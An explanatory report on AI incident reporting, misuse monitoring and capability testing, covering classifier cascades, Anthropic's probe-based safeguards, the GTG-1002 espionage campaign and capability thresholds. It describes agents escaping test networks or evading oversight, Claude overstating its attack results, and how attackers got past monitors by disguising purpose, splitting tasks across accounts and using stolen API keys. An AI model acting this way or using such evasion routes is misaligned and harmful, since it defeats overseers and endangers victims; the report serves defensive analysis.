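In general, the threshold is the loss from reporting divided by the loss from concealing an incident and being found out. Legal protection lowers the threshold by reducing the loss from reporting. Detection by outsiders, such as victims who can check their own logs, raises p, the probability that concealment is exposed, without changing the threshold.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Probability of exposure | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
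|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, no help | 2 | 10% | 1 | Silence |
| Incident, with legal protection | 0.5 | 10% | 1 | Reporting |
| Incident, with better outside detection | 2 | 30% | 3 | Reporting |
| Near miss, no help | 2 | 1% | 0.1 | Silence |
| Near miss, with legal protection | 0.5 | 1% | 0.1 | Silence |

Getting firms to report near misses is especially hard. Near misses have no victims, so outsiders seldom learn of them, and a firm that considers only its own interests will report one only if reporting it is almost no burden or brings some benefit.

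Pilots who report to ASRS can have a penalty waived. Suppose a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude and thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out and impose a suspension. Filing a report takes perhaps half an hour and removes that risk. But the waiver is valuable only because the FAA might find out anyway and punish the pilot. A developer that faces no penalty for a near miss would gain nothing from a promise to waive one. A voluntary scheme for AI modelled on ASRS would therefore work better if regulators also had rules to enforce.

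The calculation changes again if the firm can choose whether to look for incidents. Suppose it loses only 4 units if outsiders expose an incident it didn't know about, because it can plead ignorance. With a 30% chance of exposure, a firm that has found an incident would rather report it and lose 2 than hide it and lose 3 on average. But a firm that never looked expects to lose only 1.2, so the firm does better by not looking. Legal protection that cuts the loss from reporting to 0.5 would make looking worthwhile. Outside detection could do the same on its own only if it raised the chance of exposure above 50%.

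These numbers are invented, and real companies also report because their staff want to prevent harm. But the order of the costs is plausible, which suggests that a law that punishes concealment without protecting reports may discourage companies from searching their logs.

### What developers tell each other

The main voluntary channel between developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about serious risks. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains, sharing began among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

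- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act by itself

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitors or testing their models. This restriction protects trade secrets. The Forum also designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no figures that an outsider could use to judge this claim.

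A warning about a new jailbreak is useful to every member and doesn't embarrass the sender much, since the technique may work on everyone's models. An account of how a company lost control of its own agents is more embarrassing. Members also can't share news of an incident that nobody has found. Matias and Zhang recount that OpenAI's evaluation failure in the summer of 2026 prompted other developers to look for similar incidents of their own. The agreement between developers had been in place for more than a year by then.

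The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep sharing separate from mandatory reporting because companies would share less if telling a competitor about a problem could trigger a duty to tell the government. It also argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because a broad mandate would send officials too many minor reports. The calculation above supports the point about incentives, since a duty to report makes companies less willing to share. But the Forum's members are also the companies that a broader mandate would bind. Their agreement does not yet include governments, although the Forum is exploring this, so six companies could learn of a near miss without any public official being told.

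### The ten practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA

Three US agencies have described what a government reporting channel might receive. They are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. On 16 October 2026 they issued ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because an executive order requires it.

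| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give an agent only the access that its task requires |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs that record them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Pause similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved |
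| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Send near misses to NIST and the NSA |

An "SI control incident" is one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes cases where the operator left those limits implicit and cases where the agent hacked nothing. An unauthorised payment or a message to a stranger can count.

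An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to attack a dummy network with no connection to the internet. If the agent escapes the network and probes a stranger's server, that is a control incident even if it does no damage. If the agent finds a password that would let it out, but an engineer cancels it first, that is a near miss.

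An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, if an agent obeys hidden text on a web page telling it to send its users' files to a thief, the agencies do not count this as a control incident. Ordinary misuse is also excluded, such as the hospital attack in the earlier example, because the attacker gave the model its instructions.

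The exclusion separates cases in which the agent departed from its task from those in which an attacker steered it, and existing channels for reporting cyberattacks can take many of the attacks. But the victim suffers the same loss in either case. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects to the exclusion and to the focus on organisations that train and test agents. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims, he writes, was training or testing an agent at the time. The gap he describes is real, though his company may gain from demand for protection.

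The exclusion also makes an incident's classification depend on its cause, which may take weeks to establish. A developer that finds an agent has sent files to a stranger may not know at first whether the agent had read a planted instruction. It could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to share until it has ruled that out. The agencies could prevent this delay by also inviting reports of suspected control incidents.

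Comparing developers will also be difficult. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, so one company may record a near miss where another would record a routine blocked request. The agencies leave work on scoring the severity of incidents for the future.

Under the reporting practices summarised by lawyers in the National Law Review, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and meet any legal reporting duties. They should then voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, explaining what the agent did without permission and why. They should also inform the public where appropriate and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, "as early as feasible".

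Like NASA, NIST has no power to punish those who report to it, but voluntary guidance can't give developers an equivalent of the FAA's waiver. The lawyers note that the document doesn't address legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications from a court, and they advise companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations. That would protect the company but could make it slower to share what it finds. The lawyers also expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If courts agree, a developer caught ignoring them would have more to lose, which would strengthen the case against concealment in the calculation above.

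The agencies may fill some of these gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information among the areas for future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also considering guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction, and plans a standing group to exchange lessons.

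### OpenAI's promise to Singapore

Companies also make promises directly to governments. On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. The request came after OpenAI told Australia late about a breach of a government website. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company gave no deadline and was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

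The promise lets OpenAI decide when it is confident. If an engineer notices strange traffic on 1 March and the company becomes confident on 1 April, it can keep the promise and still leave the victim exposed for a month. Under Illinois's rule, the deadline runs from a reasonable belief, which a court can at least examine.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. A company could satisfy both by sending a short notice when it has good reason to suspect an incident and adding the analysis later, as the European Code already requires. This would also address the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that tight deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports, provided the company has to include only what it knows in the first notice. OpenAI says it supports legislation and, eventually, international standards.

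### Why several industries run both

The case for voluntary reporting is that people describe their mistakes more candidly when they don't expect punishment, and that they can report events too minor or unusual for a statute to cover. Mandatory reporting captures more of the events it names and can make companies count them the same way. In one analysis, 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database came from manufacturers that were legally required to submit them.

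A mandate can also change how companies behave. A study cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

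Voluntary report counts are a poor basis for comparing companies. If two developers each have 100 near misses and one reports 40 while the other reports 5, the more open one looks eight times as dangerous. If regulators used these counts to rank developers, they would soon receive fewer reports.

A voluntary scheme can achieve wide coverage when people have little to lose by reporting. Reporting of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States is mainly voluntary, yet the FAA learns of an estimated 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. Nobody blames a pilot for hitting a bird, and the collision usually leaves evidence. AI incidents inside a developer are more like medical errors, because they embarrass the people who know about them and may leave no trace elsewhere.

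Mandates can also reduce candour. Companies that fear lawsuits may write less down, which leaves investigators with fewer records. Others comply as narrowly as they can. One car manufacturer told US regulators that a problem was not related to safety, but later recalled cars for the same problem.

Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting because investigators need different information about crashes and near misses. Airlines must report a crash because investigators need to know immediately which aircraft was involved and who was flying. For a near miss, investigators mostly need an honest account of what the crew misunderstood, and can do without the names. Similarly, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, while staff and patients can report lesser ones voluntarily.

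A country with both mandatory and voluntary reporting has to stop companies from using the protected voluntary channel to avoid the mandatory one. ASRS does this by excluding accidents and crimes. An AI scheme could likewise protect reports of near misses, but give no protection to a developer that reports a theft of its model's weights only through the voluntary channel when the law requires a mandatory report.

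Mandatory reporting can also come with legal protection, as it does in US cybersecurity law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Nobody can use the report itself as evidence in a lawsuit, though courts can still obtain the underlying records. Regulators can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely from the report. Congress passed the act in March 2022, but the duty to report does not begin until CISA issues a final rule. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, while CISA was asking for more technical detail on its existing incident reporting form.

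## Finding misuse in usage data before harm occurs

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. When people misuse a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the earliest evidence is usually in their prompts and the model's answers. No staff could read all of that text, so software scans it first and sends a small part to human reviewers.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a common arrangement. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, check each exchange as it happens, and slower classifiers review whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically review aggregated logs. Staff then sort the resulting alerts. A developer can also review an account's full history.

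| Stage | What it receives | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick classifier | Every exchange, while the model is still answering | A score, which can stop the answer or call in the slower classifier | Requests unlike its training examples |
| Slower classifier | The few per cent of exchanges with high scores | A refusal or an alert | Everything the quick classifier let through, and steps of a plan that look harmless one at a time |
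| Account history | All of one account's exchanges and alerts | A list of accounts to investigate | Work spread over several accounts |
| Aggregated logs | Summaries of very many conversations | Groups of similar activity, including new kinds | Rare events, and anything that finishes before the next review |
| Human investigation | Alerts, account records and tips from outside | Bans, warnings to victims, better classifiers | Whatever nobody has flagged, and events outside the developer's service |

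### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The quick classifier in its newer design is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes internally as it writes. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one openly published model needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

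The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd word does not set off an alarm. If the average gets too high, a separate language model reads the question and answer together. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result passes a threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the slower classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system in 2025. At the new rates, 100 million queries would lead to about 5.5 million checks by the slower classifier and 50,000 refusals.

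The 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes any queries that really were dangerous, so the false positive rate can't be higher. But it is an average over all users, and some will get more false alarms than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biology laboratory should expect more false alarms than a law firm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes a similar two-level design for Google's models, handles this by measuring false positives separately for different kinds of harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two levels, but its quick classifier looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while theirs looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

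Real traffic can't show what share of misuse a classifier catches, so Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version of its system. They tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an attack that succeeded on more than five of the questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

| System | Share of real queries refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
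|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The probe system costs far less to run. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the comparison with 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's later version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The evidence on security is also weak. If the probe system were exactly as vulnerable as the system in the row above it, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The results also depend on who attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found ways past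 the system in the third row that worked across the whole subject.

### One hundred dangerous conversations in 100 million

Suppose that 100 conversations out of 100 million are dangerous. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of them and wrongly flags about 100,000 others, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At five minutes per alarm, an investigator would need more than 8,300 hours to check them all, or about four years of full-time work.

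Now suppose that the flagged conversations go to a slower classifier with 90% sensitivity and the same false positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the quick one's. The slower classifier keeps 90% of the 95 real cases, or about 86, and 0.1% of the false alarms, or 100. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and one investigator can check all 186 in two days. But the system now misses about 14 dangerous conversations, up from five with the quick classifier alone.

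The large drop in false alarms depends on the two classifiers making independent errors, and they may well not. A toxicology student who asks how a nerve agent affects the body may set off both classifiers for the same reason. The next table keeps the slower classifier's overall false positive rate at 0.1% but varies how often it repeats the quick classifier's mistakes.

| Share of the quick classifier's false alarms that the slower one repeats | False alarms left | Real cases left | Share of alarms that are real |
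|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 100 | 86 | 46% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 86 | 8% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 86 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 86 | 0.09% |

If the slower classifier repeats even one in ten of the faster one's mistakes, investigators face 10,000 false alarms instead of 100. In the worst case, it removes no false alarms and still misses nine real cases.

Correlated misses, on the other hand, help slightly in this design. The slower classifier would miss 10 of the 100 dangerous conversations if it read them all. If those 10 include the five the quick classifier already missed, the slower one misses only five of the 95 it receives, so 90 real cases reach the investigators instead of the 86 expected if the misses were independent. Correlated misses hurt detection if the developer instead raises an alarm whenever either classifier flags a conversation. The two classifiers would then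 both miss one dangerous conversation in 20 if their misses were fully correlated, compared with one in 200 if they were independent.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on how much real classifiers' errors overlap. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They measured this on attacks by testers, so it is mostly evidence about missed attacks. It provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic, where overlap does the most damage.

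Their 0.05% refusal rate would mean 50,000 flagged queries in every 100 million. A developer can accept that many refusals, because a student who gets no answer loses little and no employee has to read the exchange. It is far too many for investigations that could end in a ban or a call to the police, so the right threshold depends on what happens after a query is flagged.

### What an account's history adds

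Counting alarms by account can shorten the list. Suppose a harmless customer has 200 conversations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. About 18% of such customers will have at least one false alarm that year, but only about 0.1% will have three or more. Someone who holds five dangerous conversations, each with a 95% chance of detection, will almost certainly trigger at least three alarms. A developer that investigates only accounts with three or more alarms will therefore miss very few real cases and avoid nearly all the false ones.

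The calculation again assumes that errors are independent, but the toxicology student could trigger three false alarms in one evening. An investigator who sees the whole account can often resolve such a case, because the student's other conversations are about lecture notes and exam dates.

An account's history also contains failed attempts. In Anthropic's tests of the probe system, outsiders found only one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. An attacker who needed close to that many attempts would give the developer many chances to notice, provided the developer could connect the accounts they came from.

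Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It summarised each account's activity and concluded from the summaries that high-risk users now stand out less by technical skill than by how they organise the model's work. It also extended its probes to look for such behaviour. The number of bans does not show how many similar accounts Anthropic missed.

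### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers look for harms that their designers have thought of. To find others, a developer has to explore its logs, and those contain people's medical worries, business plans and love letters. Privacy-preserving aggregate analysis is a way to learn what large numbers of people are doing without having staff read what any one of them wrote. Anthropic described one such system, called Clio, in December 2024. In outline it works like this:

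1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups the summaries by similarity of meaning.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a tiny group could identify someone.
4. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes private details that have slipped through.
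5. Analysts see only the groups, their sizes and how they change.

Anthropic said Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts producing text to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a classifier that checked one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag.

The minimum group size makes this method poor at finding rare dangers. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, they will never see the 100 dangerous conversations in the earlier example as a group, even if all 100 are about the same weapon. A lower minimum would reveal more but protect people's privacy less. Somebody also has to trace a group back to the accounts behind it before closing them, which undoes part of the protection. Even without this tracing, Sidhu and colleagues caution, aggregation and pseudonyms do not guarantee privacy, since researchers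 have shown ways to re-identify people in such data.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated monitors raised an alarm, and staff investigated. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they labelled GTG-1002, was using the programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

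The attackers had deceived the model about the purpose of the work and split it into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that the company's monitors include classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or files. He did not say which monitor had detected the activity.

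Graham said Anthropic detected the misuse no more than two weeks after the first offensive activity it could confirm. Staff investigated for the next ten days, banning accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. An account identified late in the investigation could therefore have been in use for more than three weeks. Anthropic published its report in November, about two months after it detected the misuse.

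Two weeks is slow compared with the pace of the attack. In an example from Anthropic's report, Claude took two to six hours to break into a database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. By the time the bans began, the group had broken into a handful of its targets and taken data from some of them. It also appears to have passed its access on to other teams, and closing a Claude account does not revoke that access. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but Anthropic has not said how many failed because of the bans, so the amount of harm the detection prevented is unknown.

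Even with full records of what the model did, the investigators had to work out what had really happened, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This slowed the attackers down, but it also makes a transcript in which Claude reports a theft weak evidence that one took place. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, so confirmation has to come from the victim.

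Several security specialists were unimpressed by the report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the report a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler, who doubted that the attackers could get the model to do things that nobody else could. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks the AI had actually sped up. These doubts are mainly about how much the model contributed, and they barely challenge the account of how the attacks were detected.

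Another complaint matters more for detection. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let one victim recognise an attacker that has struck another. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. There are decent reasons not to show attackers what gave them away, but an organisation without such an agreement could not check its own systems, and if Anthropic had missed a victim,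 that victim would not have found out.

Later cases suggest that detection is still slower than attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of extortionists went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. Another attacker targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate an average detection lag. But they show that a monitor has to work within hours to stop attacks like these before anyone loses data.

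### Work spread over several accounts or companies

GTG-1002 used many accounts, each carrying out parts of the attacks on different targets. Graham told the House that such parts often seem harmless on their own but form a malicious pattern when viewed together.

A monitor that sees only one part of an attacker's plan has much weaker evidence than one that sees all of it. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack that requires four kinds of help, and that attackers request each kind ten times as often as other users do. Seeing one such request raises the chance that a user is an attacker from one in a million to one in 100,000, which is too low to act on. The chance stays that low for each account if the attacker splits the four requests across four accounts and nobody links them. Seeing all four requests from one user raises the chance to about one in 100, if the requests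 are independent of each other, and that could justify a closer look.

A developer can try to link accounts on its own service through payment details, network addresses or similar behaviour, but it can't do this for accounts at another company. If the four requests go to four developers, each sees only one, and to connect them the developers would have to share information about customers who have so far done nothing clearly wrong. Anthropic shared technical indicators from the GTG-1002 case with other developers, but only after it had recognised the attack on its own. Such sharing is more useful for detecting the same group's next attack than for piecing together the first.

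Sidhu and colleagues add that companies building their own products on a model hold some of the evidence. The model's developer may see a single business customer when thousands of people are using the product.

Theft can also make misuse harder to detect. Customers' software uses an API key to identify itself to a developer. The key works like a password and determines who gets the bill. Anthropic found that criminals increasingly steal these keys, and that their activity then appears under the legitimate owner's name. The owner's long record of harmless use, which would normally count in the account's favour, helps to hide the misuse. One politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks.

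### Models that run out of sight

Anybody can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see how they use it. None of these stages works in that case, so the developer's last chance to look for danger is before it publishes the weights.

Private models also distort what developers learn from the misuse they catch. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-sponsored group would normally do better to build something in-house than to use Claude, where it was likely to get caught. She inferred that GTG-1002 wanted people to notice. This is a guess about motives, and the group may have chosen Claude because it was the better model. But her starting point is sound, because the attackers in developers' threat reports all chose a monitored service, and the most careful attackers may not appear in them.

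Strict monitoring could increase this effect. Suppose that 100 people plan serious misuse and a developer's system catches 86% of those who use its service. If 40 of them switch to private models, the number caught falls from 86 to about 52. The system's measured sensitivity is still 86%, but about 48 of the 100 now go undetected. The developer therefore can't tell from its own data whether a fall in detected misuse means that there is less misuse or that it has moved elsewhere. Even if it has moved, monitoring may have done some good if the private models are less capable.

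### What people notice and monitors do not

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of how often automated monitors miss incidents. It analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, the figure mentioned earlier, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%.

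The incidents were slow responses, failed deployments and bad answers. Some of the difference is probably temporary, because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Another cause is likely to last longer. A monitor that measures speed and error messages can't detect a fast, well-formed answer that is wrong or inappropriate, so users were often the ones to report these cases. Misuse is similar, because a model that helps a burglar is working without any technical fault.

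A developer therefore needs a way for victims, customers and its staff to reach the people who investigate alerts. For example, the owner of a stolen API key may notice an unexpectedly large bill before any classifier flags the theft.

Outside reports can also help estimate how many cases the monitors miss, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose that in one year the monitors find 60 cases of misuse and outsiders report 20, of which the monitors had already found eight. The monitors therefore caught 40% of the cases that outsiders reported. If they caught the same share of all cases, there were 150 in total, including 78 that neither group found. The estimate assumes that monitors and outsiders find cases independently. In practice, large, clumsy attacks are easier for both groups to notice, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the true number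 of missed cases is probably higher than 78.

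## Detecting a jump in what models can do

Usage monitors can't reveal a new ability until somebody uses it. To find it sooner, developers and outside researchers have to test the models. But nearly every new model beats the last one at something, so testers also need a way to tell a jump from ordinary progress.

### A departure from a forecast

Under a strict definition, a jump is a result outside the error range of a forecast stated beforehand. Without the error range, every small deviation would count as a jump.

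Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such a forecast for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To estimate the error range, Epoch refits this trend to 500 resampled versions of its data and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. Using data from before 3 September 2026, it forecast a central figure of 165.3 for that date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch scored it at 167, which is within the range and so ordinary progress on this measure.

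The upper end of the 90% range is 5.5 points above the trend, so a model could arrive almost five months ahead of the trend without counting as a jump. Even if the trend holds, about one record-setting model in 20 should land above the range by chance. Someone who checked one new model against 20 independent measures this way would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Researchers used to argue about whether jumps were real. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy at each step rises from 80% to 90% and then 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% and then 60%. Both measures are useful for detection.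 An attacker needs every step to work, so the sudden rise in complete successes is a real danger, but someone who had measured accuracy at each step would have expected it.

### Tests, thresholds and retests

A developer can look for dangerous abilities at several points:

1. Before training, it forecasts what the model will be able to do, partly from how earlier models improved with more computing power.
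2. During training, it runs short tests on unfinished versions, called checkpoints.
3. Before release, it runs the full set of tests, ideally with the model's safeguards switched off, and lets outside testers do the same.
4. After release, it tests again when it updates the model or when someone finds a better way to use it.

Outside researchers then compare the results with the trend across companies.

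A test needs a level at which somebody must act. Many developers set these levels in a frontier safety policy, a commitment to take certain precautions once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. Under the European Code of Practice, developers should define at least one tier of capability that no model has reached yet, and estimate when their own models might pass the highest tier. They should also run lighter tests at "trigger points", which can depend on how much computing power training has used, the stage of development or who has access. A framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight,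 below the "red lines" that can stop a release.

OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, its first launch at that level. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model to reach Critical. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that a Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. The two decisions were less than seven months apart, so a developer that tested every six months would have tested only once between them.

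OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, a harder test of the same kind, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%. Because a model may have seen old flaws in its training data, OpenAI also built a test from flaws of the previous three months. Business Standard reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing, which it could not have done from memory.

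Steady progress will eventually cross any fixed threshold, so a model can reach one without a jump in capability. A developer that planned only for jumps would have no precautions ready for a dangerous model produced by predictable progress.

Evaluators also need to repeat tests when a model changes but keeps its name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. A rule that required tests only for models with a new name would not have covered the newer checkpoint.

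### How far a model can move between tests

Much of the evidence on trends uses time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
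| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

This growth determines the safety margin, the gap between the level that triggers precautions and the level that is actually dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and a developer needs two months to put new safeguards in place. If the developer tests every six months, a model that scores just below the trigger level on one test has eight months to improve before new safeguards are ready. Its horizon would quadruple in that time, so the developer has to act at 10 hours. If the developer tests every three months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4, and the trigger level can be about 17 hours. If the test might also understate the horizon by half, the two trigger levels fall to 5 and 8.4 hours.

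Frequent tests therefore let a developer avoid restricting models long before they are dangerous. But the margin is large enough only if the horizon grows no faster than the developer assumed. Suppose a model scores 9.9 hours, just below the trigger for six-monthly tests, and the doubling time then drops to two months. The horizon reaches 40 hours after about four months, two months before the next test. Trigger points based on computing power help because they bring the test forward when training speeds up, but they would not do so when an improvement came from a better method.

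The growth rate is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A margin set in November for six-monthly tests would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth, but by February it needed to allow for 2.4-fold growth. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. It also says that its curve is not a prediction, so by the strict definition nobody can say whether these two models were a jump.

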